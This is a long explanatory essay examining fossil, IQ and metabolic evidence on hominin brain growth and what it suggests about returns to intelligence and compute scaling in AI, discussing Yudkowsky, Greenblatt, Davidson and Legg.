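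Püschel and colleagues tested this with 285 braincases. They separated each skull's species average from its difference from that average, so that they could estimate change within and between species in the same analysis. They allowed for body mass and repeated the analysis on 1,000 possible family trees. Later individuals had larger brains than earlier ones of the same species, but there was no significant trend between species over time once body mass was allowed for.

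Brain growth within species was also faster in more recent species, with a correlation of 0.74 between a species' date and its rate of growth, and it was fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues suggest that brains and culture may have driven each other's development. This acceleration counts against the simple story that each addition to the brain was worth less than the last and nothing else changed. It doesn't show that $\alpha$ was high, because $A$ could have been rising faster and faster.

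Body mass is a weak point in the data. The team had no estimate for 184 of the 285 skulls, so they drew a plausible value for each at random from other members of its species, and repeated this a thousand times. The result held across the thousand versions and under many alternative classifications of the fossils. A few bad guesses are therefore unlikely to have produced it, but the actual body masses are still unknown.

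Tattersall and colleagues think brain size increased mostly when new species appeared. They point to Africa, where they see no consistent growth between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. In Java, however, skulls attributed to *Homo erectus* average 917 ml at the oldest site, 986 ml at an intermediate one and 1,148 ml at the youngest. This is growth within a species if all the skulls belong to *Homo erectus*, but Tattersall and colleagues suspect that the youngest belong to another species. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to divide the fossils into species. Püschel and colleagues have the better test, because they tried several ways of dividing them and got much the same answer.

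### Small brains, Neanderthals and a disputed decline

Larger brains were not favored in every hominin lineage. *Homo naledi*, with an average brain volume of 512 ml from two skulls, and *Homo floresiensis*, with 426 ml from one, both lived long after other hominins had passed 1,000 ml. Gingerich takes them as evidence that "other paths were possible". Leaving them out of a time series is reasonable for tracing the ancestry of modern humans, but it also removes the hominin lineages that survived without a large brain.

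Neanderthal brains also reached modern human size. Tattersall and colleagues give an average of 1,415 ml from 25 skulls, and count at least three lineages of *Homo* whose brains grew independently. This weakens one of Yudkowsky's arguments. He reasoned that if returns on better cognition diminished strongly, rival species should nearly catch up with the leader, much as many species are about equally poisonous and none has taken over by having far better poison. He took the dominance of a single intelligent species as evidence against strongly diminishing returns. Chimpanzees didn't catch up, but other hominins had brains close to ours in size until about 40,000 years ago, and humans stand alone today partly because those relatives died out.

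Researchers disagree about whether human brains have shrunk since then. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 987 skulls, from fossil apes to recent humans, and concluded that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that this happened because people in complex societies could rely more on knowledge held by others. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) re-examined the same data and objected that 578 of the skulls came from the last 100 years and only 23 from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they averaged the *Homo sapiens* skulls within each century, they found no turning point and no trend over 300,000 years.

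DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that such averaging gives a single skull from one century as much weight as hundreds from another. They revised their data, replacing one large collection of recent skulls and adding a few from the critical period, and compared the two ends of the series. The 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before 11,700 years ago averaged 1,458 ml, almost exactly the same as their Neanderthal sample, while recent people averaged 1,304 ml. They put the decline at 100 to 150 ml and cite earlier studies from several continents that found similar declines. There is good evidence that brains shrank at some time in the last 10,000 years or so, but much weaker evidence that the decline began 3,000 years ago, since comparing the two ends can't date the change between them. Human bodies became smaller over this period too, which may account for some of the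 difference.

Neither side finds a trend in *Homo sapiens* brain size between 300,000 and about 12,000 years ago. This fits poorly with Püschel and colleagues' finding that *Homo sapiens* was among the species with fast brain growth, although they measured brain size relative to body mass. If brain size did not change in this period, human technology advanced greatly without larger brains.

Such a pause could reflect either flatter returns or greater disadvantages of a large brain. An actual decline in brain size would be more informative if better algorithms caused it, as Tattersall and his co-authors propose when they suggest that symbolic thought needed less brain. If the disadvantages and other circumstances stayed the same, the model would then imply that returns had become flatter than logarithmic in the most recent part of the record, like those of the household that already has enough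 light. But these would still be returns in offspring, which can flatten while returns in ability do not.

### Did each improvement become harder?

Yudkowsky's second argument concerns the number of improvements selection had to find rather than the size of the brain. Perhaps each improvement became harder to find, and hominins kept advancing only because selection on brains became much more intense. He accepts that selection probably did intensify, since the more hominins did with their brains, the more their success would have depended on them. But he thinks population genetics limits how far stronger selection could have hidden diminishing returns.

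A new mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction $s$ has about a $2s$ chance of spreading through the whole population. If it spreads, it takes roughly $2\ln(N)/s$ generations, where $N$ is the population size. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000 therefore has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, or about 22,000 years, to do so. If the advantage were ten times smaller, the chance would be 0.6 percent and the time about 220,000 years. Yudkowsky argues that if improvements to the brain had lost most of their value, evolution would have slowed almost to a halt.

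The calculation limits how small an advantage in offspring could become, but does not directly limit the gain in thinking ability behind it. Yudkowsky himself gives the example of sexual selection, where a tiny difference in cleverness can bring a large difference in offspring if everyone prefers the mate who seems cleverest. Contests between rivals can have the same effect, including the contest of wits that Sutskever proposed in 2017. Each mutation could add less ability than the last while the reward for being ahead stayed the same. An AI system working on a scientific problem gets no such reward for being slightly better than another system, so returns inflated by rivalry would not carry over to it.

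Yudkowsky extends his argument from evolution to machines by noting that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. He therefore expects any given stretch of progress to be easier for them. Evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*, so he would be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build a machine at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the human level.

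He admits that the two kinds of difficulty could follow differently shaped curves, and claims only that this is improbable. The comparison also assumes that AI development passes through a stage similar to *Homo erectus* on the way to human-level ability. A machine that plays superb chess but can't light a fire doesn't clearly fit anywhere on that path. Even if the claim holds, it concerns the speed of progress up to the human level and leaves open how far progress could continue.

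### Whether selection favoured thinking at all

All of this assumes that brains grew because natural selection favored better thinking. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* notes that researchers generally assume this. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities Than Brain* proposes that brains may instead have grown because bodies did. But body size can't be the main explanation, because Miller and colleagues estimate that most of the growth since *Australopithecus afarensis* came from a rise in brain size at a given body mass.

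A more developed challenge comes from a computer model described in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025). The model follows females from birth and divides their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, and the females use those skills to obtain more energy, which fuels further growth and the production of offspring. Given a set of living conditions, the model predicts how large brains and bodies will become.

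In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner used an early version of the model to search for conditions that produce a human-sized brain in a human-sized body. In the best match, individuals faced 60 percent of their challenges alone against the environment, 30 percent with a partner against the environment, and 10 percent with a partner against another pair. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills and develop less skill themselves.

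The model's results also depended on how strongly the returns on learning diminished. Returns diminish in every case that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report, meaning that additional skill helps a beginner more than an expert. Brains the size of those of *Homo erectus*, about 1,000 g, evolved even when returns diminished strongly. Brains the size of Neanderthals' or modern humans' evolved only when returns diminished weakly, which might happen if skilled individuals could keep learning from knowledge that others had accumulated. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view of the later stages of growth. But brains in the model also grew to more than twice australopith size under the sort of returns that he thought the record was evidence against.

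González-Forero's 2024 version of the model, in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, follows evolution step by step instead of calculating only its endpoint. Selection acts directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the sacs that hold eggs about to be released, because that number sets fertility. Larger brains evolve because the genetic changes that produce them also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life, so in this model the large human brain is a by-product of selection for fertility.

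This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, so it doesn't show that thinking made no difference. In the model, everyone has the same chance of survival and fertility depends only on follicles, so a larger brain can't affect fitness directly. It can still do so indirectly, through skills that bring in the energy the body uses to make everything else. When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles count these indirect effects, larger brains mostly raise fitness early in the simulated history. By the time brains reach human size, slightly smaller ones would give higher fitness.

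This last result is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, which requires evolution to adjust brain size until slightly more brain would add as much fitness as it takes away. In the model, brains end up a little too large and stay that way, because genes alter the development of several tissues together and can't shrink the brain alone. If real evolution works like this, brain size is an unreliable guide to how much the last gram of brain added to fitness.

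The model shows that brains could have grown this way, but it is far from showing that they did. Only 12 of its 26 parameters come directly from data. The researchers chose the mix of challenges to match known brain and body sizes, so the match is not independent evidence for the model. Some of the predicted histories are also wrong. Neanderthal brains reach full size much too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling.

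### The lineage that produced the observers

Hominin history is a biased sample of brain evolution, because everyone who studies it belongs to a lineage whose brains became good enough to study brains. In other lineages, brains often appear to have shrunk. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* lists birds, bats, cattle and their relatives, elephants and hippopotamuses among the groups in which some did.

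The evolution of human intelligence in our lineage may not tell us whether returns on better brains are generally good, because observers will always find that their own ancestors succeeded, whether success was common or extremely rare. Suppose that one lineage in ten would reach human intelligence if returns were generally good, and one in a million if they were generally poor. Finding that a randomly chosen lineage had reached it would favour good returns by 100,000 to one. Our lineage was not chosen at random, so on this reasoning its success favours neither hypothesis. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and some methods treat the existence of observers as evidence that observers arise easily.

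Timing may recover some of the lost evidence. Yudkowsky draws on a 2012 analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, and on earlier work by the economist Robin Hanson. He asks the reader to imagine many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when every lock takes ten hours or more on average. Very few finish. Those who do spend an average of about 50 minutes on each lock, whether it would normally take ten hours or a hundred, because anyone who spends too long on one runs out of time.

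If human intelligence depended on several steps so improbable that most planets would not last long enough for all of them to happen, those steps should be spread roughly evenly over Earth's history. With five such steps in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than seven million years is under 1 percent. Yudkowsky concludes that the evolution of humans from apes was probably not one of them. The origin of life and the first multicellular organisms are better candidates.

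The short time this step took is evidence about Earth as a whole, where many lineages were evolving at once. A step can be nearly impossible for any one lineage and still happen quickly in one of them, so the speed doesn't show that larger brains are usually an advantage. It also isn't evidence about returns above the human level. A lineage can ask about returns as soon as it is intelligent enough, and its fossil record up to then would look the same whether returns collapsed just beyond that point or continued undiminished.

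## From brain size and IQ to gains from computing power

Fossils don't show how well hominins could think, but researchers can scan a living person's brain and test that person's reasoning. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used the link between brain size and IQ to estimate how much an AI might gain from more computing power. He measures the input in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the hardware counts as a tenfold increase. He measures the output in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit for how much a population varies. One SD on an IQ test is 15 points, so someone who scores 115 is one SD above average and ahead of about 84 percent of people.

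He uses brain size and IQ to estimate a gain of perhaps 2 to 6 standard deviations (SD) for every tenfold increase in training compute. A gain of 6 SD would take a system from the human average to roughly the level of the best person in a billion. He gives the calculation limited weight and puts it in a footnote, but it is one of the few numerical estimates that extrapolate from brains to machines.

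### From a correlation to a gain per tenfold

Greenblatt starts from a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, which means that people whose brains are one standard deviation (SD) larger than average score about 0.3 SD above average on IQ tests. He takes one SD of brain size to be 12 percent. Twenty successive increases of 12 percent make a brain about ten times larger, which by his calculation corresponds to an IQ gain of about 6 SD (20 × 0.3).

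In general, if $r$ is the correlation and $v$ is one SD of brain size as a fraction of the average, the gain in IQ per tenfold increase in brain size is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{r}{\log_{10}(1+v)}$$

With a correlation of 0.2 between brain size and IQ, and a spread in brain size of 10 percent, or 0.041 orders of magnitude, the slope is $0.2/0.041$, or nearly 5 SD of IQ per order of magnitude of brain size.

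Applying this to AI requires an assumption about how much computing power corresponds to a larger brain. If training compute grows in proportion to brain size, the slope stays the same. But AI developers who make a model ten times larger usually also train it on about ten times more data, which takes about a hundred times more compute. Ten times more compute then makes a model only about three times larger, so Greenblatt halves the slope, from 6 SD per tenfold increase in brain size to 3 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

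He also considers whether larger brains have more synapses (connections between neurons) for their size. If the number of synapses increased with the square of brain size, the slope would again be 3. For a case halfway between proportional and squared growth, he gives a slope of 5, though his inputs yield about 4.

Halving the slope probably underestimates the benefit of extra training data. People with larger brains don't get ten times more experience to learn from, so the correlation between brain size and IQ includes no gain from extra data. Halving the slope accounts for the computing power used on that data but leaves out the improvement it would bring. Greenblatt mentions this as a reason why even 6 could be too low. However, a brain ten times larger also does ten times more computing whenever it thinks, whereas a model trained with ten times more compute does only about three times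 more when it runs. Allowing for this, he would lower 6 to 4 or 5.

### Davidson's use of the same evidence

Tom Davidson had used brain size for a related purpose, to study the speed of AI takeoff, in a 2023 report for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do only 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. The smaller this gap, the faster AI can cross it.

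Davidson assumed that a 10 percent larger brain would add about 5 IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", as he put it, he estimated that a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, or 8 SD, which seemed to him enough to cross the gap. The gap is then two orders of magnitude of training compute if a tenfold larger model needs a hundredfold more compute, or one if compute grows only in proportion to size, as it does for a brain learning over one lifetime.

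His figure of 5 points implies a correlation of about 0.33 if one standard deviation of brain size is 10 percent. With a correlation of 0.24, which is closer to recent estimates, a tenfold larger brain would add about 87 IQ points. Gaining 120 points would then take nearly three orders of magnitude more compute instead of two.

Other evidence pointed to a wider gap, so Davidson's overall estimate was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. For example, GPT-3 used about 300 times more training compute than GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size. In a simple version of his model, in which AI does not yet speed up its own development, investment crosses a gap of four orders of magnitude in about eight years and a gap of two orders of magnitude in two or three years.

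The blog Astral Codex Ten, in an explanation of the model, makes the same objection as Davidson, that differences between people are a poor guide to the order in which machines acquire skills. AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays, which some people can't, while failing at things that nearly everyone can do. The objection is to reasoning from human brain size, which differs by less than one order of magnitude between a more able person and a less able one who might manage 20 percent of jobs.

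### How strong is the correlation?

The first study to compare brain scans with IQ, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 students. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015) combined 148 samples totaling more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. It concluded that earlier work had overestimated the link, partly because researchers were more likely to publish strong results.

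Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, extended this to 194 samples and more than 26,000 people. They ran the analysis in many defensible ways, varying which studies they included and how they combined them. The correlation between brain size and IQ ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of the results were no higher than 0.26. For healthy people it was 0.24. Better intelligence tests gave stronger correlations, averaging 0.31 for the best group of tests and 0.19 for the next best.

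Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided the bias towards strong results by publishing their plan before they analysed the data. They used brain scans of 13,608 British adults over 40, who had each answered up to thirteen reasoning questions in two minutes. After allowing for sex, age, height and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and test scores. Such a short test measures ability imprecisely, which weakens the correlation, and correcting for this raised it to as much as 0.25.

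Their results also let us check the slope without relying on how widely brain size varies. An extra 100 cm³ of brain was associated with a test score 0.14 SD higher. For a 1,500 cm³ brain, an extra 100 cm³ is an increase of 0.028 orders of magnitude, so the slope is again $0.14/0.028 = 5$ SD per tenfold increase in brain size.

### Do larger brains cause higher scores?

Brain size and IQ could be correlated even if a larger brain gave no benefit. A prosperous childhood might improve both growth and test scores. Greenblatt suggests that ageing and harmful mutations could each shrink the brain and also impair it in other ways. The University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* (2015) reported that the 2015 analysis by Jakob Pietschnig's team gave no evidence of a causal role for brain size. It also pointed out that people with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain,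 typically score below average.

Comparing siblings removes many of these alternatives, because siblings share parents and much of their upbringing. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. The correlation within families was 0.18 in a sample of 1,022 people with brain scans and 0.19 in another sample of 2,698, where they used head circumference instead. Earlier studies with fewer than 100 people had missed the effect.

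Genetic data can help test whether larger brains raise intelligence. If they do, any gene variant that enlarges the brain should also tend to raise IQ. A variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, because it could work by some other route, such as fine-tuning synapses. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 most strongly linked to IQ shifted brain volume in the same direction. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* used a related method and found that genes for a larger head in infancy were associated with higher intelligence scores, while genes for a longer or heavier baby were not.

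So larger brains probably do cause somewhat higher scores. But Lee and Morris note that the one-directional pattern weakens as larger studies add more variants. They think volume may be a proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. If so, the slope for volume doesn't show what a tenfold increase in the real cause would do.

The table gives the slope, in SD of IQ per tenfold increase in brain size, for correlations from these studies. If data grow along with the model, half of each figure is the slope per tenfold increase in compute.

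| Correlation | Where it comes from | Slope if one SD of brain size is 10 percent | Slope if it is 12 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest result of Pietschnig and colleagues | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.18 | Siblings, Lee and colleagues | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.24 | Healthy people, Pietschnig and colleagues | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.30 | Assumed by Greenblatt | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.37 | Highest result of Pietschnig and colleagues | 8.9 | 7.5 |

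The sibling figure is the most relevant because it is the most likely to reflect cause and effect. It implies a slope of about 4 SD per tenfold increase in brain size, or 2 SD per tenfold increase in compute if compute grows with the square of brain size. Greenblatt's range of 2 to 6 is therefore a reasonable reading of the human data, though the upper end requires a stronger correlation than most recent studies find.

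### Extending the line beyond the data

A larger problem is that the estimate is extrapolated far beyond the range of brain sizes it comes from. If one SD is 10 percent, nearly everyone's brain is between 25 percent smaller and 33 percent larger than average, so the largest healthy brains are less than twice the size of the smallest. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is about four times as wide as that range.

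Very different curves look alike over so short a range. Greenblatt assumes that IQ rises by the same amount each time brain size is multiplied by a given factor. Nave and colleagues fitted a line in which each additional 100 cm³ adds the same amount. Going from 1,500 to 1,800 cm³ adds 0.40 SD on the first assumption, with a slope of 5 SD per tenfold increase, and 0.42 SD on the second. That difference is too small for any study to detect. But at 15,000 cm³ the first assumption gives a gain of 5 SD and the second a gain of almost 19 SD. A curve that levelled off at 2,000 cm³ would fit nearly as well and give a gain of less than 1 SD.

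Nave and colleagues found that the relationship between brain size and ability seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with the smallest and largest brains. This is only weak evidence of levelling off, because few people have such brains. Greenblatt's calculation assumes a line that never levels off, so the correlation can't reveal a ceiling on ability. At most, it is evidence about how quickly ability rises with brain size near the human average.

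The slope also mispredicts the difference in test scores between men and women. In the British sample, sex and brain volume had a correlation of 0.62, so men's brains were larger by about 1.2 SD on average. At 0.19 SD of test score for each SD of volume, men should have outscored women by about 0.24 SD, or 3.5 IQ points. The actual differences in scores were small. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features of women's brains, such as a thicker cortex, may compensate. The slope holds among people of the same sex but fails between two groups whose brains differ in more than size. That is a reason to doubt that it extends to computers, which differ from brains far more than men's and women's brains differ from each other.

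### Chimpanzees and other primates

A human's brain is about 3.5 times as large as a chimpanzee's, a difference of 0.54 orders of magnitude. With a slope of 4.8 SD per order of magnitude, the average chimpanzee should be about 2.6 SD below the average human, at an IQ of 61. About one person in 200 scores that low. These people can generally talk, and many hold jobs and run their own households, none of which a chimpanzee can do. Even with the steepest slope in the table, the average chimpanzee would be less than 5 SD below the average human.

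Therefore, either brain size matters much more between species than among people, or most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from something else. Candidates include the organisation of the brain, the number of connections per neuron and what humans learn from one another. Greenblatt cites evidence that chimpanzees have fewer synapses per neuron in the neocortex. Davidson thought the comparison with chimpanzees, like the evidence from IQ, supported a small compute gap, but that inference attributes the whole difference to brain size.

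Effective compute measures an improvement in design by the extra hardware that would have had the same effect. If no enlargement of a chimpanzee's brain would produce a human mind, then no amount of extra hardware is equivalent to the human design, and a slope showing the capability gained per tenfold increase in computing power can't account for its advantage.

Comparisons among other primates suggest that brain size does matter between species. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues combined laboratory studies and found that some primate groups did consistently better than others across different tasks, with great apes doing best. The next year they reported that brain mass predicted these results better than brain mass corrected for body size, which fits the poor record of the encephalization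 quotient. In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. Species that did more of one tended to do more of the others, and those with larger brains did more overall.

An experiment from 1999 shows how hard it is to turn such results into a slope. Michael Beran and colleagues tested 116 animals from 12 genera of non-human primates. Each animal learned which of several objects brought a reward, then had to adapt when the experimenters switched the reward. Genera with larger braincases did better (a correlation of 0.83), but body size correlated slightly more strongly with performance (0.87). Beran's team also seem not to have allowed for related species resembling each other. They still used the line relating scores to braincase size to estimate scores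 for extinct hominins. The line gives about 13 for a chimpanzee-sized braincase of 405 ml and 59 for a human one of 1,330 ml, but no living non-human primate has a braincase large enough to check the second figure.

It's also unclear whether differences in cognitive ability between species are the same kind as those between people. Some researchers think a single general ability underlies both, a view Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues favour. Others think that differences within a species come largely from harmful mutations, while differences between species reflect how their brains are built. If they are right, a slope from IQ tests has no bearing on chimpanzees, and applying it to machines would be even harder to justify.

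### What more compute has done for AI models

Greenblatt also estimated the gain directly by comparing AI models on exams that people take. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SD on the SAT for university applicants, by 1.2 SD on the LSAT for law school applicants, and by 1.9 SD on a calculus exam. He puts the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, which implies a gain of around 1 SD per tenfold increase. He found a similar gain across the later models o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each was about 1 SD better than the one before in competitive programming and on a mathematics contest, and he thinks each used roughly ten times more compute in the stage of training that rewards correct solutions.

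The game-playing program AlphaGo Zero seems to have improved faster, at perhaps 2 to 4 SD per tenfold increase in compute. But that figure comes from progress within a single training run, which can exaggerate the effect of compute. It also includes the benefit of searching through future moves during play. Greenblatt thinks the gain without search might be closer to 1 SD.

His working figure is about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase in computing power, with very wide uncertainty. It assumes that developers use part of each increase to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, so a developer who put the whole increase into ability might gain more. Six tenfold increases would add about 7 SD at his working figure and 29 SD at the 4.8 SD per tenfold from the human data.

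The direct comparisons deserve more weight than the brain data for predicting AI, as Greenblatt also thinks, because they involve actual machines and increases in compute. But the compute figures are partly guesses, the exams cover a narrow set of skills, and the models are several generations old. An exam also can't measure further gains once a model answers nearly everything correctly. Greenblatt expects AI to move closer to the steeper returns seen in brains as it becomes strongly superhuman, but the human data come from people of ordinary ability and offer little support for that.

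### Standard deviations beyond the human range

An IQ score records how a person ranks against other people. Test designers give the test to a large sample, rank the results, and assign scores that follow a bell curve. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98 percent of people, not that they think 30 percent better than someone who scores 100. The step from 100 to 115 also need not represent the same difference in ability as the step from 130 to 145.

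IQ ranks people against one another, so the scale stops being meaningful above the highest-ranked person. On a bell curve, one person in a billion is 6 SD or more above average, so only a handful of people alive today would score that high. Davidson's 120 points, or 8 SD, corresponds to about one person in 1.6 quadrillion. No test could establish what such a person can do, and if a machine answers every question correctly, we learn only that it has reached the test's maximum score.

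Greenblatt tries to make the larger SD values meaningful by imagining many Earths. In a profession of two million people, the best person is roughly 5 SD above the median. The best across 500 Earths would be 6 SD above it, and the best across 400,000 Earths would be 7 SD above it. He thinks the brain's physical limits would cap human variation somewhere around 7 to 9 SD. Beyond that range, an SD value refers to a bell curve that no population follows.

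Greenblatt also considers a different scale, on which each tenfold increase in compute improves a system's rank by a factor of 20. For someone 2 SD above average, that is a gain of about 1 SD, so the two scales nearly agree. For someone 5 SD above average, it is only about half an SD. After six tenfold increases, a system that began near the best human researchers would be about 7 SD above the middle of its profession on the rank scale and 11 SD above it on the standard-deviation scale. Exam results for ordinary people can't show which scale is right. He prefers standard deviations because the best Go programs now seem further ahead of human players than the rank scale would allow.

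Go ratings can measure skill beyond the human range. Players gain or lose points depending on whom they beat or lose to, so a program's rating can keep rising as long as it beats other programs. Researchers can therefore measure how much ten times more compute adds to a program's rating, even when no human can compete with it. But these ratings measure success at only one game, and IQ points don't convert into them at a fixed rate.

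## The claim that machines escape the limits on brain growth

Many people who expect AI to go far beyond humans think that the demands of food, childbirth and a long childhood stopped brains from growing while more brain would still have been useful. They argue that machines can keep growing because they don't have to be born or raised, and data centres take their power from a grid. Nobody can check what a brain ten times the usual size would do, because nobody has one.

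Shane Legg argues from hardware that machines escape the limits on brain growth in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He calls the brain "a mobile processor" and compares it with a data centre on four measures.

| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about 1 million |
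| Signals per second on one channel | 100 | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Speed of a signal | 30 metres per second | speed of light | 10 million |

Legg expects machines to surpass human intelligence much as cranes surpass human strength. But he allows that some abilities may stay near the human level because the problems take too much computation.

The four ratios overlap, so multiplying them would be a mistake. For example, signals in a larger machine have farther to travel. A signal moving at 30 metres per second crosses 15 cm of brain in 5 milliseconds, while one moving at the speed of light crosses a data centre 300 metres wide in a microsecond. The second crossing is 5,000 times quicker, which is a big advantage but much smaller than the ten-million-fold difference in signal speed.

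Yudkowsky uses the same contrast to explain why he expects an AI's ability to grow much faster than human knowledge and technology have. Humans invented farming, science and computers, but could not use them to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. An AI could use its gains to make all of these improvements to itself, for instance by buying time on more servers.

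Both arguments assume that the drawbacks of larger brains stopped brains from growing, and that larger brains would have meant more ability. After decades of research, biologists agree that large brains have serious drawbacks but disagree about which one mattered most.

### Paying for a large brain

In *Brains and guts in human evolution*, Aiello gives an energy budget for a 65 kg man at rest. His body uses 90.6 watts, of which his brain uses 14.6, or 16 percent, somewhat less than the 20 percent most writers quote. The brain of an average mammal of his weight would use 3 watts. Weight for weight, brain tissue uses about 22 times as much energy as resting muscle. Yet the man's whole body uses no more energy than that of a typical mammal his size, so some other part of his body must use less.

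In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that the saving came from the gut. Few organs use enough energy to make a difference. The heart and kidneys have to match the size of the body, and the liver has to store fuel for the brain. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that 19 kg of it, or 70 percent of the man's total, would have to be replaced by tissue that used none. That leaves the gut, which can shrink if the diet is easy to digest.

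The extra energy used by the large human brain closely matches the energy saved by the small human gut. The brain weighs 850 g more than expected for a primate of human size, and the gut weighs 781 g less. A kilogram of brain uses 11.2 watts and a kilogram of gut uses 12.2, so each difference comes to about 9.5 watts. Among 18 other primate species, those with large brains for their bodies tended to have small guts, with a correlation of −0.69. *Homo ergaster* also had a larger brain and a narrower abdomen than the australopiths.

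The hypothesis then failed a larger test. In 2011 Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared 100 species of mammal, 23 of them primates, and subtracted body fat so that it would not distort the comparison. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) reports that the test found no tendency for mammals with larger brains to have smaller guts, or for any other expensive organ to be smaller. Mammals with large brains usually have less fat, according to *Big brains explained* (Potts, 2011), but a researcher points out in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* that this pattern seems to be missing among primates. Aiello told the same outlet that the new data were a significant improvement on those of 1995.

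A pattern that is absent across mammals could still have occurred in one lineage, and human guts are small. But hominins may not have needed the energy saved by a smaller gut, because they also obtained more energy. Human metabolism is high for an ape, though perhaps ordinary for a mammal. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) found that, after allowing for body size and activity, humans use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans.

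*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* argues that a brain's energy use depends on its number of neurons rather than its size. The usual estimate is 6 kcal a day per billion neurons. Humans have about 58 billion more neurons than chimpanzees, which would require about 350 kcal a day. The extra 400 kcal could therefore fuel the larger brain without energy savings from a smaller gut.

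### How many hours a day can an ape eat?

If hominins paid for their brains by finding more food, the time available for eating could have set a limit. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, worked out where it would lie for a primate that eats only raw food. Their calculation comes to

$$H = \frac{70M^{0.75} + 6N}{25.4M^{0.526}}$$

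where $H$ is hours of feeding a day, $M$ is body mass in kilograms and $N$ is the number of neurons in billions. The top line is the energy that the body and brain need each day, and the bottom line is the energy gained in an hour of feeding, both in kcal.

A 70 kg person with 86 billion neurons needs about 1,690 kcal a day for the body and 516 for the brain. At 237 kcal an hour, getting that much energy takes a little over nine hours of feeding. With a chimpanzee's 28 billion neurons, the same person would need less than eight. Gorillas feed for about eight hours a day and occasionally for ten. A primate that fed for ten hours every day could support at most 113 billion neurons, only about 30 percent more than humans have, in a body of no more than 64 kg. This is one of the few attempts to estimate the biological limit.

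Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel concluded that *Homo erectus* and later hominins could not have fed their brains on raw food. They think cooking solved the problem, because it makes food easier to chew and digest.

The weak point of the formula is its denominator, the energy a primate takes in per hour. For eleven species that live mostly on plants, they estimated this rate by dividing daily energy needs by hours spent feeding, rather than measuring it directly. The result is the rate at which these animals happen to eat, and a hominin with stone tools and meat could have taken in energy faster.

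Cornélio and colleagues redid the calculation for human foragers. They raised the body's energy needs by almost half to allow for an active life, but they also raised the hourly gain. Hunter-gatherers such as the Hadza of Tanzania obtain about 430 to 1,000 kcal per hour of foraging. At 500 kcal an hour, the same 70 kg person could get enough food in about six hours a day without fire. The earliest clear signs that hominins controlled fire date from about 790,000 years ago, long after some *Homo erectus* skulls had exceeded 1,000 ml. Early fires may have left no trace, but the cooking hypothesis holds only if many of them did. The team also fed mice raw or cooked beef for four days and found no advantage in cooking. This result contradicts an earlier experiment and is too slight to settle much about hominins.

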